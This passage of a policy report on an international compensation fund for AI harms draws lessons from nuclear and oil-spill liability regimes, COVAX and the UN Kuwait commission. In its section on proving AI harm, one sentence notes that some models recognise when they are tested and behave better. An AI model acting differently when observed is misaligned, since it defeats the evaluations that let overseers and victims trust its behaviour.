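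Instead, governments paid their own people. West Germany spent several hundred million marks, much of it compensating farmers who could not sell their milk and vegetables. Britain restricted sheep sales on nearly 10,000 farms and paid farmers £1.30 for each animal that inspectors had to check for radioactivity. It lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. In 2009 German hunters were still receiving about €425,000 a year for wild boar too radioactive to sell.

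After the Chernobyl accident, an affected farmer's compensation depended on the wealth and goodwill of their own government. The accident led states to link the Paris and Vienna conventions in 1988 and to adopt the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC) in 1997. Russia has since joined the Vienna Convention but not the CSC, so a similar accident there would still bring no international funding.

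### Fukushima: a state that could borrow

Japan belonged to no nuclear liability treaty when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Its law made the operator, TEPCO, liable without limit but required only ¥120 billion of financial security. Private insurers did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state paid that sum under a separate contract with TEPCO. The ¥120 billion was about 1% of what victims and local authorities have received since.

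The rest came through a public body that parliament created that summer. The government gives this body bonds, which it cashes to fund TEPCO's compensation payments. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators repay the state over several decades through yearly contributions, and TEPCO pays extra when it makes a profit. In 2012 the state also bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO shares, which gave it control of the company. Operators that had no part in the accident, and their customers, are therefore helping to pay for it.

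Japan joined the CSC in 2015. If it had been a member in 2011, and the international fund had been as large as it is now, the other members' contributions would have covered about 0.2% of the compensation paid so far.

Japan managed without a fund because the government could borrow large sums and had an industry to charge afterwards. Nearly all the victims lived in Japan, so the government was helping its own voters. A poorer country might not have been able to raise the money, and it would have had less reason to borrow for people across a border. Foreign victims of an accident in a poorer country would therefore depend most on the treaty ceiling.

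### *Erika* and *Prestige*

The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999. About 7,000 claimants asked for more than twice the oil Fund's ceiling, which was then SDR 135 million (€185 million), so the Fund at first paid half of each accepted claim. It later raised the rate to 80%, where it remained in late 2002 while some claimants went to court, according to MarineLink's *IOPCF Issues Update* (2002).

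The Fund raised the payment rate for Erika claims to 100% in 2003, once the total of valid claims was clearer (Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fund agrees to pay 100% of Erika claims*). It could do so partly because the French government and the oil company Total had agreed to collect on their claims only after all other claimants had been paid. French courts later made Total pay further damages, including for harm to nature that the Fund does not cover.

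The *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002, after spilling about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil that reached Spain, France and Portugal. The Fund's ceiling had not changed. In May 2003 its Executive Committee limited payments to 15% of each loss, because claims would far exceed the money available and nobody yet knew by how much (IOPC Funds, 2003). France's environment minister said on television that the decision was premature, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Prestige payments limited*.

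The Fund later paid 30% on certain conditions (IOPC Funds (2019)). Spain received about €115 million after providing a bank guarantee and promising to pay all Spanish claimants at that rate. The French government agreed to be paid last. Spain had already made state money available to compensate its victims in full (IOPC Funds (2018)).

In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the captain and the insurer to pay more than €1.5 billion to Spain, France, the region of Galicia and 269 others (Insurance Journal, *Spain Supreme Court Orders $1.7B Compensation for 2002 Prestige Oil Spill*, 2018). A Spanish court then told the Fund to pay its remaining €28 million. The Director proposed holding back €800,000 for French claimants and €4,800 for Portugal so that all claimants would be treated equally (IOPC Funds, *Prestige*, 2019). The final payment rate was 15.22%, almost exactly the cautious rate the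 Fund had first set.

The *Prestige*'s insurer, the London P&I Club, had put up the €22.8 million that the treaty required. In 2019 Spain obtained a judgment against it for over €855 million. But its policy had a "pay to be paid" clause, under which the insurer owed nothing until the shipowner had first paid the victims (HFW's *Prestige sinks arbitration agreement floats*). The policy also required disputes to be arbitrated in London.

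The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the Spanish judgment because it contradicted earlier London arbitration awards, according to the law firm Travers Smith. On 28 October 2026 the UK Supreme Court went further and held unanimously that Spain and France owed the insurer damages for suing in Spain instead of arbitrating. Blueconomy's *Prestige, la Corte Suprema dà ragione all'assicuratore* (2026) says that the sums the arbitrators set still stand, while La Voz de Galicia's *Varapalo definitivo por el Prestige* (2026) reports that the amount is not yet fixed.

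The Fund still lists the case as open. It is trying to recover money in France from the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the ship and claims sovereign immunity, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2025). A French court ruled that the Fund had sued too late. The Fund argued on appeal that it had ten years to sue, and it had filed two weeks before that period ended (IOPC Funds, 2025).

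Spain's attempt to collect from the insurer shows why an AI treaty should not rely on a private policy for money above the compulsory amount. The treaty should let victims claim directly under every policy that counts towards the ceiling, and bar insurers from using pay-to-be-paid clauses against them.

### How the shortfalls raised the ceiling

In October 2000, ten months after the *Erika* spill, states agreed to raise the oil Fund's ceiling by half, to today's SDR 203 million. The increase took effect only in November 2003, too late to cover the *Prestige* spill. Meanwhile, the European Commission had proposed a separate European fund that would pay up to €1 billion. A regional fund could have weakened the worldwide one, so members of the 1992 Fund drafted an optional third tier of compensation instead.

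The *Prestige* sank before states had adopted the proposed Supplementary Fund. A diplomatic conference created it six months later, in May 2003, with a combined ceiling of SDR 750 million. At the exchange rate the 1992 Fund used for the *Prestige*, that would have been about €953 million, enough to cover most of the spill's losses that were eligible under the Fund's rules. Two disasters and a credible threat of a rival scheme had led states to raise the ceiling more than fivefold in under four years.

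The 1992 Fund's ceiling has been SDR 203 million since 2003. With inflation of 2.5% a year, that amount would have lost over 40% of its buying power by now.

### Why the first payment is small

When losses may exceed the ceiling, a fund has to pay early claimants before it knows how many others will claim. Suppose a fund has $300 million, the first claimants have lost $200 million, and total losses could end up between $500 million and $1 billion. The table shows what happens if they reach $1 billion.

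| Rate paid to the first claimants | They receive | Left for the other $800 million of losses | Rate for later claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | $100 million | 12.5% |
| 60% | $120 million | $180 million | 22.5% |
| 30% | $60 million | $240 million | 30% |

Only the 30% rate treats all claimants equally. It is the money available ($300 million) divided by the highest plausible total of losses ($1 billion). If losses turn out to be only $500 million, the fund can raise everyone to 60% with a second payment. If the fund set its first rate too high, it would have to ask claimants such as fishers and shopkeepers to return money.

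Cautious first payments are hard on people who need money at once, because a business that receives 30 cents in the dollar may fail before the second payment arrives. Governments can help by agreeing to collect last, as France did after both spills. If governments held $400 million of the $1 billion in claims and agreed to wait, private claimants would receive 50% instead of 30%. It works better still for the state to pay victims itself, as Spain did, but only if it can afford to.

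A fund can also rank claims by type. The 1997 amendment to the Vienna Convention puts claims for death and injury ahead of other claims, while the oil Fund normally pays every admissible claim at the same rate. The Brussels convention lets a member state set fair criteria for sharing the money if damage is likely to exceed €1.5 billion, as long as the criteria do not discriminate by nationality or residence.

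AI harm would make the first estimate even harder, because victims might not discover a loss for years. An AI fund should probably pay small injury claims in full straight away and pro-rate the rest. If 10,000 people in the $1 billion example each claimed $2,000, paying them in full would take $20 million. The rate for everyone else would drop only from 30% to about 28.6%.

### Half the money for victims abroad

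The CSC's national tier compensates domestic and foreign victims without discrimination. Under the IAEA text, victims everywhere can claim on half of the international fund, but only victims outside the state where the reactor stands can claim on the other half.

Suppose an accident causes SDR 800 million of damage at home and SDR 200 million abroad. If the courts divide each layer in proportion to unpaid losses, the result is as follows.

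| SDR million | Victims at home | Victims abroad |
|---|---|---|
| National tier (300) | 240 | 60 |
| First half of the international fund (59) | 47 | 12 |
| Second half (59) | 0 | 59 |
| Total received | 287 | 131 |
| Share of losses paid | 36% | 65% |

Without the rule, both groups would receive about 42%.

The case for the reserve is that foreign victims took no part in the decision to build the reactor and may not have benefited from it. They must also claim in the courts of the country where the accident happened, under its law. That country's government is likely to give its own citizens extra help, as governments did after Chernobyl and Fukushima. The reserve also gives states without reactors a reason to join.

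Reserving half of the international fund for victims abroad means that two people with the same injury can receive very different sums because one lives across a border. The state that had the accident also contributes to the fund, so its taxpayers help pay for a half that victims in their own country cannot claim. If all the damage is at home, that half is unavailable even when victims are badly short of money.

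A state can avoid the split by guaranteeing at least SDR 600 million, without discrimination, before any accident. The whole international fund is then open to both domestic and foreign victims. This is sensible, because foreign victims give up their priority in return for a national tier twice as large. In the example, the two groups would together have about SDR 718 million, and each would receive 72% of its losses.

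A similar reserve would suit an AI fund that also covered victims in the developer's own country. Americans can sue an American developer at home, but a clinic in Ghana may not find a court that will hear its case. The treaty should release any unused reserve to domestic victims after a fixed period, perhaps three years. If nobody can identify the developer, there is no way to tell which victims are domestic, so all victims should share the money equally.

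### How much loss private insurers can carry for AI

The ceiling for AI also depends on how much private insurance can pay first. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) estimates that one company can hold at most about $20 billion of cover. Single policies for airlines and nuclear operators run to the low billions, and some companies hold several.

The figure is a limit for one company, not the whole market. Trout estimates that American property and casualty insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion across all their policies, backed by about $1.1 trillion of spare capital. They can promise so much because they do not expect all their clients to claim at once. A fault in one widely used AI model could harm thousands of those clients on the same day.

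AI developers' insurance also falls far short of the $20 billion limit. Munich Re's policies for AI errors cover at most $50 million. Ordinary policies almost always exclude war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, and most set a limit per claim far below the policy's total. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

Trout thought that the largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim from their own resources, but that many start-ups could not. Some of those start-ups have since grown much larger, so the risk of being unable to pay now applies mainly to smaller developers.

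### The effect of an expected rescue

Even if insurers offered more cover, developers might not buy it. Trout argues that they may count on the government to help after a major disaster or to save an industry it considers vital. Economists call this form of moral hazard "charity hazard". Even without a bailout, emergency services, relief for victims and cheap government loans spare the company some of the cost.

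Developers who expect the government to cover some of the damage also have less reason to buy insurance. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. A fair premium for full cover is $20 million a year. If the developer expects the government to absorb half of the damage, the policy saves it only $10 million a year on average, so it has little reason to pay $20 million. Bessent's statement that the US government would not take on AI companies' liability reduces this effect only if developers believe it.

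The effect may be weaker than this suggests. A disaster could bring harsh regulation instead of a rescue, and Trout, looking briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, found that the companies received little government charity. Nobody has measured how much AI developers count on being rescued.

Trout reports that explicit government guarantees for American nuclear plants and terrorism cover, which set in advance the point where public money would begin, led companies to buy more private insurance below that point. An AI treaty could do the same by making insurance compulsory up to a stated amount and publishing the fund's ceiling above it.

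A high ceiling also increases moral hazard. Trout is especially critical of funds that charge a flat levy, such as the American oil spill fund, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

### A ceiling that contributors could pay

The earlier example of a levy assumed that AI companies earn $200 billion a year in member states. A $20 billion ceiling would equal 10% of that revenue, or 2.5% a year if the companies paid over four years. If the disaster halved their revenue, they would pay 5% a year. Either charge would be heavy but probably bearable. Losses that reached a $200 billion ceiling would take a whole year's revenue from every contributor, when some might be close to bankruptcy.

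A ceiling of about $20 billion is therefore near the top of what an AI levy could support on these assumptions, and states might well agree on less. The ceiling should rise automatically, for example by staying at 10% of the previous year's revenue, because AI is growing much faster than the oil trade. If revenue doubled, it would reach $40 billion without a new treaty. The ceiling should not fall after a disaster, when victims need the money most.

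### Losses beyond any ceiling

No ceiling discussed here would cover a civilisation-scale loss. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so an AI disaster that destroyed 5% of one year's output would cost at least $5.5 trillion. A $20 billion fund would pay victims less than half a cent in the dollar. American property and casualty insurers could cover about a fifth of the loss if they spent all their spare capital on it.

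In the largest catastrophes, the fund's payers would be among the victims. AI companies might have no customers, and governments, which normally borrow in an emergency, might find no one able to lend to them. Trout treats truly existential losses as uninsurable and argues for insurance against them only because steps that prevent smaller catastrophes may also make the largest ones less likely. A compensation fund would reduce that risk only if its levy or its right of recourse made developers more careful.

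## Handling claims: proof, procedure and payment

A fund can pay victims only after someone has decided who suffered a loss, how large it was and what caused it. Paying quickly means checking claims less thoroughly, which lets in false ones. The international oil pollution funds investigate losses and ask for evidence. The COVAX vaccine programme uses a medical panel to review claims and a formula to set payments. The United Nations Compensation Commission paid fixed sums to hundreds of thousands of people for losses caused by Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

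### Proving a loss to the oil Funds

The IOPC Funds require a claimant to show a real loss, state its amount and establish a reasonably close link between the loss and the oil. The claimant must also sign a declaration that the claim is accurate and accounts for any income from clean-up work, aid organisations or the government during the same period.

Invoices, accounts, work sheets and photographs count as evidence. If a claimant has too few documents and it would be unreasonable to ask for more, the Fund can estimate the loss with an economic model, provided the model uses real data from the same industry. The Fund refuses to value damage to nature this way. A fisher's lost income is easier to estimate because other fishers' catches and prices are known.

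The Fund and the ship's insurer usually jointly hire experts to assess the losses, but decide the claims themselves. They aim to acknowledge a claim within a month and give a first answer within six, although a large spill can take longer. A claimant in financial hardship can receive part of the money early. For small claims, the Fund's Executive Committee can approve a "fast track", in which the experts check only briefly that the loss occurred and that the spill caused it. A claimant who disagrees with a fast-track offer needs new evidence to have it reconsidered, and the second offer may be lower.

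A claimant who still disagrees can go to court, but in most incidents nobody has needed to.

### *Princess Empress*: 40,869 claims

The tanker *Princess Empress* sank off Oriental Mindoro in the Philippines on 28 February 2023 with 800,000 litres of fuel oil aboard. Many people on the affected coasts live by small-scale fishing, and few had records of their normal catch. A month later, the Fund and the insurer opened a claims office in Calapan. Its staff also travelled to temporary centres, some in places that were hard to reach, and interviewed claimants one by one.

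The table uses figures from the IOPC Funds for 12 March 2026, with pesos converted at about 55 to the dollar.

| Type of claim | Received | Approved | Rejected | Approved share of the sum claimed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up and prevention | 80 | 73 | 6 | 84% | $29.5m |
| Fishing | 37,885 | 34,931 | 2,935 | 60% | $20.7m |
| Tourism | 2,901 | 2,013 | 885 | 10% | $0.1m |
| Property damage | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0% | Nothing |
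| Total | 40,869 | 37,017 | 3,829 | 71% | $50.3m |

The 52 clean-up payments totalled more than the 35,097 fishing payments, which averaged about $590 each. The Fund and the insurer approved only about a tenth of what tourism businesses claimed, partly because most lacked even the minimum documents. An expert visited the area several times to find a way to assess their losses.

The Fund engaged a local university team to study how the spill had affected fishing, and used the results to assess similar claimants together instead of investigating each fishing family's losses from scratch. The study took until March 2024. In the meantime, from September 2023, the Fund and the insurer made provisional payments to 8,825 fishers, averaging about $240 each. They approved final sums for 23,238 fishers after the study, then for 9,030 fish traders in October 2024. Most claimants had no bank account,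 so payments went through a remittance company, and each large batch took months.

Some provisional payments were too high. The Fund paid fishing claimants about $14,000 more than it finally approved, which is less than 0.1% of the total. This is good evidence that a fund can pay something early without losing much money, although it does not show how well the study's averages matched each family's real loss. According to Mindoro Today, operators of larger boats, known locally as *pangulong*, were still pressing for recognition after the Fund had rejected their claims.

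The three-year time limit also pushed some claimants to sue while the IOPC Funds were still assessing their claims. The Philippine authorities did not submit their main claims until late 2025. The Coast Guard asked for about $4.8 million, of which the experts had provisionally accepted a tenth by March 2026 while they waited for more information. Seven government agencies sued to protect their rights, as did some local authorities and individuals. A lawsuit preserves the claim, and the parties can still settle, as the IOPC Funds (2025) explained to claimants. But making people sue at that stage is wasteful, and a fisher without a lawyer could easily lose the right to compensation. An AI fund should suspend the time limit once a claim is filed with its own office.

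### COVAX: a medical panel and a formula

COVAX was an international programme that supplied Covid-19 vaccines, many of them to 92 lower-income economies. Manufacturers wanted governments to cover the cost of any lawsuits, which poorer governments could hardly afford. COVAX therefore set up a scheme in 2021 to compensate people seriously injured by its vaccines. Donors financed it through a charge on each dose. The planned charge was 10 US cents, which would raise $100 million from a billion doses (Cullinan, 2021, *COVAX Planning Per-Dose Vaccine Levy To Fund Compensation Scheme*).

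The COVAX scheme is open to citizens, residents and refugees in the 92 economies, and to the heirs of those who died. Applying is free, but the scheme covers only death or permanent impairment, including impairment from birth. Claimants need evidence from a registered health professional who thinks that the vaccine, or the way it was given, caused the injury. A private American company, ESIS, runs the scheme and appoints a panel of nurses to review applications. A second panel, of nurses and physicians, hears appeals, according to WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program*.

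The panel asks whether the vaccine was the "most probable cause" of the injury. A claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine defective. But if the panel thinks there is a 40% chance that the vaccine caused a stroke and a 60% chance that high blood pressure did, the claimant gets no compensation.

Successful claimants receive a lump sum equal to 12 times their country's annual output per person, multiplied by a harm factor. The University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS* lists the factors.

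| Harm | Factor | Payment where output per person is $2,000 | Where it is $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impairment of 75% or more | 1.5 | $36,000 | $9,000 |
| Death, or impairment of 50% to 75% | 1.0 | $24,000 | $6,000 |
| Impairment of 25% to 50% | 0.5 | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| Impairment of 10% to 25% | 0.25 | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| Impairment below 10% | 0.1 | $2,400 | $600 |

The scheme also pays $100 for each day in hospital, up to 60 days. The formula is quick to apply and hard to dispute, but it pays four times as much for the same injury in one country as in another. At $24,000 for each death, the $100 million from a billion doses would compensate about 4,200 deaths, or roughly four per million doses, before any running costs.

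In return, claimants give up their right to sue. The lump sum is "in full and final settlement of any claims", according to DispatchLIVE's *WHO to pay compensation for Covid-19 vaccine side effects under Covax scheme* (2021). This protects the manufacturers from lawsuits, and also protects the governments that had promised to reimburse them.

Tran credits the vaccine schemes with rapid and predictable compensation, but it is hard to tell whether the COVAX scheme provided it. The University of Oxford researchers could not establish whether the scheme publishes data on claims and payments, and there seems to be no public total for either. The Star's *No Kenyan paid for Covid vaccine harms* (2024) reported that nobody in Kenya appeared to have received any compensation by September 2024. Kenya's regulator said the most common side effects were minor, such as headaches and fever, which the scheme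 does not cover.

If COVAX paid very few people, the rarity of serious injuries is probably only part of the reason. European regulators estimated in 2021 that about one person in 100,000 who received the AstraZeneca vaccine developed an unusual clotting disorder. COVAX distributed that vaccine widely. At that rate, 100 million recipients would include about 1,000 cases. Doctors may have missed many of them, because diagnosis takes blood tests and scans that a rural clinic may not have. A patient also had to know that the scheme existed and find a doctor willing to blame the vaccine.

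The deadlines made this harder. The scheme covers a vaccine only if the patient received it within two years of the manufacturer's first release of that vaccine anywhere in the world. Richer countries received most of the early doses, so the two years had often started some time before a poorer country began vaccinating. The period for submitting claims ends two to three years after that, and on 30 June 2027 at the latest, so some claimants may still have time.

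National vaccine schemes also differ greatly in how often they accept claims. Japan approved about 74% of Covid vaccine claims, France 27%, South Korea 26%, the United States 3% and the United Kingdom less than 3%, according to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*. The vaccines were much the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the rules on proof and on which injuries qualified. Japan was among the countries that revised their criteria for deciding causation.

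### Kuwait: 2.7 million claims

After Iraq's army left Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council declared Iraq liable for the direct losses its invasion had caused and set up the UN Compensation Commission to compensate claimants. Claimants did not have to prove who was responsible. Governments collected most of the claims from their own people and sent them to the Commission in Geneva, which sorted them into six categories.

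| Category | Who claimed, and for what | What the Commission paid |
|---|---|---|
| A | People who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait | $2,500 each or $5,000 a family; $4,000 or $8,000 if they made no other claim |
| B | People with serious injuries, or whose close relatives had died | $2,500 each, up to $10,000 a family |
| C | Individuals who lost up to $100,000 | An assessed sum, often with the help of statistics |
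| D | Individuals who lost more than $100,000 | An individually assessed sum |
| E | Companies | An individually assessed sum |
| F | Governments and international organisations | An individually assessed sum |

The Commission gave priority to the first three categories, which contained nearly all the claims. A person in category A needed only simple evidence of having left during the occupation or the war. Staff compared the claims by computer with records of people who had crossed borders, joined evacuations or lived in Kuwait. They accepted the claims that matched and checked samples of the rest. For category C they also used statistical models to compare a claimant's losses with those of similar people.

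The Commission received about 2.7 million claims for $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion to roughly 1.5 million claimants, about 15 cents for each dollar claimed. Egypt submitted about 1.2 million of the claims in one filing, for wages that migrant workers had sent home from Iraq but that never arrived. Most of these claims failed. The largest award, $14.7 billion, went to Kuwait's state oil company.

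The Commission paid awards from a share of Iraq's oil export revenue. The Security Council first set that share at 30%, then cut it to 25% in 2000, to 5% in 2003, and further in later years. Iraq sold very little oil under UN sanctions until the end of 1996, so many people had an award before the Commission had the money to pay it. The Commission made its last payment in January 2022.

Fixed sums were probably the only practical way to compensate so many people, but they did not reflect individual losses accurately. A labourer who left with a suitcase received as much as one who lost a houseful of furniture, unless the second also claimed in category C. Iraq had little chance to challenge individual claims, although its oil revenue paid for them. This was easier to justify for a state that had invaded its neighbour than it would be for a developer whose product had failed. Category A sensibly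 offered claimants a choice. Someone with modest losses could take the higher sum and make no further claim, while someone with larger losses could take $2,500 and go on to prove the rest.

### Ukraine: recording claims before there is money

The Council of Europe set up the Register of Damage for Ukraine in 2023. Since April 2024 Ukrainians have been able to file claims through Diia, their government's app, for losses that Russia's invasion has caused in Ukraine since 24 February 2022. The Register first accepted claims for damaged or destroyed homes and has added other types of loss in stages. It checks whether a claim is eligible but does not decide how much it is worth.

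That will be the task of an International Claims Commission for Ukraine. About 35 states signed its treaty in The Hague on 16 December 2025, when the Register held more than 80,000 claims. The treaty needs 25 ratifications and enough money for the Commission's own costs before it takes effect. The signatories had not agreed where the compensation itself would come from. Russia rejects the process and can veto any Security Council attempt to impose a claims process on it, as the Council did on Iraq.

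Claimants may therefore wait many years, but the Register can collect photographs, ownership records and witness accounts while they still exist. A similar register for AI incidents would be cheap, and states could start one before agreeing on a fund. It would be particularly useful for preserving digital evidence, which companies often delete after weeks or months.

### Why AI is harder to prove

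A laboratory can match oil on a beach to the tanker it came from, but the victim of an AI system may see only the result, such as a wrong dose or an empty database. The developer or the company that deployed the system holds the records that would explain it. Tran argues that this imbalance consistently puts claimants at a disadvantage. A foreign victim may not even know that an AI was involved. Australia did not find out until almost three months after the Medicare intrusion.

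To reconstruct what happened, an investigator needs the instructions the system received, its outputs, the tools it used, the time of each step and the exact version of the model. Developers often update models or withdraw old versions, so if nobody has kept the version that caused the harm, an investigator can test only its successor.

Even the right version of a model may behave differently when it is run again. Most chatbots and agents generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. An agent's behaviour also depends on websites and files, which may have changed since. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

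Repeated tests can still provide useful evidence. Suppose a patient received the wrong dose, and either the AI system or a clerk made the mistake. Investigators run the system 10,000 times on the same case, and it gives the wrong dose 200 times, or 2%. If clerks make that mistake in 0.5% of cases, there is an 80% chance that the system caused the error, and the claim passes COVAX's test. If the system had failed only 20 times, or 0.2%, the chance would fall to about 29% and the patient would get nothing. A system that makes a rare mistake across millions of patients could hurt thousands, none of whom could show that it was the most probable cause.

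### Three rules and their errors

A fund can require the developer to keep logs (records of what a system did) and use them to decide claims. It can presume that the AI caused the harm unless the logs show otherwise. Or it can declare that a system failed between certain dates, and pay everyone who used it then and suffered the kind of loss that the failure causes.

A hypothetical case shows the errors each rule produces. Clinics in several countries use the same AI dosing assistant, and 10,000 patients who received wrong doses claim $5,000 each. The assistant caused 3,000 of the wrong doses and clinic staff caused the other 7,000, but the fund does not know this. Reliable logs survive for half of each group. Fully compensating the 3,000 patients whose wrong doses the assistant caused would cost $15 million.

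| Rule | Sound claims refused | Unsound claims paid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logs must show that the AI was the cause | 1,500 | None | $7.5m |
| The fund presumes that the AI was the cause unless the logs show otherwise | None | 3,500 | $32.5m |
| The fund declares an event and pays every patient | None | 7,000 | $50m |
| The fund declares an event and pays every patient 30% | None, but each gets only $1,500 | 7,000, at $1,500 each | $15m |

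The last rule costs the right amount in total, but it pays most of the money to people whose cases were not the assistant's fault. The fund could estimate the 30% share from the 5,000 cases with logs, since the assistant was at fault in 1,500 of them. That estimate works only if the missing logs resemble the surviving ones, and a developer that chose which logs to keep could make the share look much smaller.

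Requiring logs as proof leads to the fewest false payments, and it suits large claims, where an investigation costs little compared with the sum at stake. But it makes a victim's claim depend on someone else's record-keeping, so the duty to keep logs should last at least as long as the victim has to claim, and should also cover each model version. Developers could also regularly send the fund a hash of the logs, a short code calculated from them that changes if anyone edits them. The fund could then detect altered logs without storing them.

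Logs can contain medical records and trade secrets, so a claimant should not normally receive the whole file. The fund's experts could read it in confidence and give the claimant the relevant part and their reasons. The oil Fund uses outside experts similarly, but its claimants know more about their own losses than the experts do. A person claiming for harm from AI would have to trust the experts on the central question, which is a strong reason to keep the right to go to court.

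The revised European Product Liability Directive already lets courts presume a causal link in some difficult cases. A presumption gives developers a reason to keep good logs, because if a developer can show what its system did, it avoids paying unsound claims. In the dosing example, complete logs would save the developer $17.5 million.

The presumption works badly when nobody can trace the system, because there is no developer to rebut it. A company that had carelessly deleted its own data could blame an unknown agent, and the fund would struggle to disprove it. In these cases the claimant should have to produce some evidence from its own systems, such as a record of the intrusion. This requirement will exclude some honest victims, especially small organisations that keep few records, but without it the fund could end up paying for ordinary computer failures.

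**Payment by event.** Declaring an event lets one investigation, with far more money and expertise, answer the hard question that thousands of victims would otherwise each face. Something similar happened with Kuwait, where the Security Council had settled Iraq's responsibility before anyone filed a claim. Payment by event is also the best rule for small losses. In the earlier example of an agent's error that costs 50,000 people $300 each, checking every claim at $400 apiece would cost $20 million, more than the $15 million the victims lost. The fund could instead check a random 1,000 claims for $400,000. If 920 were sound, it could infer that roughly 90% to 94% of all the claims were too. Paying every claim in full would then waste about $1.2 million, far less than the cost of checking them all.

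If the fund refuses to declare an event, however, none of the event's victims are paid. The developer would have good reason to resist a declaration, which would be expensive and bad for its reputation. A declaration could also describe the event too narrowly. A University of Oxford (2026) briefing gives the example of the Pandemrix flu vaccine, whose link to the sleep disorder narcolepsy nobody had foreseen, although manufacturers had made similar vaccines for decades. An AI fund that paid only for failures it already recognised would miss cases like that. People outside the declared dates or types of harm should still be able to bring an individual claim, and the fund should be able to widen the declaration later.

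A fund should decide small claims together for each event and pay a fixed sum. It should decide large claims individually, with a presumption against any developer whose logs are missing. Like the Kuwait commission, it could offer a higher fixed sum to people who give up any further claim. Under COVAX, such a waiver protected manufacturers from lawsuits, which made sense when governments urgently needed vaccines. An AI fund should instead take over the claimant's right to sue, as the oil Fund does.

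## Governing the fund

Oil companies pay for the 1992 Fund but have no vote in its Assembly. Governments run the Fund, and each member state has one vote, whether its companies receive 246 million tonnes of oil a year or none.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | All 123 member states | Sets the budget, levies and rules; appoints the Director |
| Executive Committee | 15 states that the Assembly elects | Decides new questions about which claims to pay |
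| Director | One official, with a small staff | Runs the organisation and settles claims within set limits |
| Audit Body | Six people from member states and one outside expert | Checks accounts, internal controls and risks |
| Investment Advisory Body | Three financial experts | Advises on banks and foreign currency |

Most Assembly decisions need a simple majority of the states that vote. Appointing the Director takes two thirds, as does deciding to stop pursuing a company that has not paid its levy. The Assembly needs more than half its members to attend. Only 60 did in April 2025, so a substitute body called the Administrative Council met instead. That November the Assembly counted remote delegates toward the quorum for the first time and opened with 64 states present. In principle, 33 votes would then have been enough to set a levy, and 38 members had received no contributing oil in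 2024. States whose companies pay nothing could therefore set the levy for everyone else, although this power would be hard to abuse because levies follow actual claims.

The Executive Committee gives large oil importers more weight. Seven of its 15 members must come from the 11 states that receive the most oil, and eight from the rest. No state can serve more than two terms in a row, and a state that is behind with its oil reports cannot be elected. The committee that took office in November 2025 includes Antigua and Barbuda, Kenya and the Marshall Islands. India, whose companies pay the largest share of contributions, sat on the previous committee but is not on this one.

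Under the IOPC Funds' *Internal Regulations of the International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund* (2025), the Director can settle every claim from an incident if the total cost to the Fund is unlikely to exceed SDR 4 million (about $5.4 million). For larger incidents, the Director needs permission from the member states. In a typical case, the Committee let the Director settle any claim that raised no new question of principle (IOPC Funds, 2003). Without permission, the Director can still make provisional payments of up to SDR 8 million per incident and report them afterwards. Claims staff can approve up to £75,000 for a single claim.

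The Assembly can give the Director instructions, but the treaty forbids the Director and staff to take them from any single government.

Contributors usually pay in pounds, while victims lose money in other currencies. In 2025 the Fund expected to pay about £45 million for the *Marine Honour* spill, partly in US dollars and partly in Singapore dollars. The IOPC Funds' *Report of the Joint Investment Advisory Body* (2025) recommends covering half of the US dollar amount in advance but only a quarter of the Singapore dollar amount, because the Singapore dollar estimate was less certain.

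Associations of oil companies, tanker owners and insurers attend the meetings as observers, who can speak and submit papers but not vote. The Assembly reviews observers' status every three years, and in November 2025 it kept all of them, including some that had attended irregularly. The observers include an association of coastal regions but no organisation of fishers or hotel owners.

### When a national court disagrees

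A claimant who rejects the Fund's decision can sue it, normally in the country where the damage occurred. Once the judgment is final, it binds the Fund and is enforceable in every member state. The Assembly cannot overturn the judgment, but it can reduce the payment if the money does not cover everyone. In one incident the Committee limited payments to 40% of what courts had awarded, because the IOPC Funds did not yet know the total of valid claims.

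Courts do not always follow the Funds' decisions. The IOPC Funds' *Review of the International Compensation Regime* (2003) describes a country whose law made no provision for pro-rating, so claimants could argue for full payment of every judgment. Those who won first would then have emptied the Fund before others reached court. Another country suspended the treaty's three-year deadline whenever a criminal case was under way, and one spill led to lawsuits in five courts. In several cases judges knew the Funds' position and gave it little weight. In May 2003 the Funds adopted a resolution stressing that courts should take their decisions into account, but it was not binding on the courts (IOPC Funds, 2003).

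According to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, Spain's Supreme Court rejected the Fund's argument in the *Prestige* case that the Assembly decides how to divide the Fund's money, because Spain's constitution gives judges the power to enforce judgments. The IOPC Funds reported to members that the Fund still sent the Spanish court its own list of what each claimant was due, and held back the small sum reserved for French and Portuguese claimants.

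Member states had already argued about an earlier ruling in the case in April 2016, when Spain defended its court and several delegations shared the Director's concerns (IOPC Funds 2016). The shipowners' association ICS, an observer, publicly criticised the ruling the same week (ICS 2016), but neither ICS nor the delegations could change it.

The 1971 Fund, which the 1992 Fund replaced, refused to pay a Venezuelan court judgment. In May 1997 the tanker *Plate Princess* discharged 8,000 tons of polluted ballast water in Venezuela. A fishermen's union later won damages, and the court ordered the 1971 Fund to pay £58.8 million, although the Fund was not a defendant. Its member states told the Director four times not to pay, most recently in a decision of IOPC Funds (2012). *Legal Basis for the 1971 Fund to Refuse to Pay Compensation*, a legal opinion by Mensah (2012), sets out the Director's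 reasons, which were that the claims had come too late and the judgment did not qualify for enforcement.

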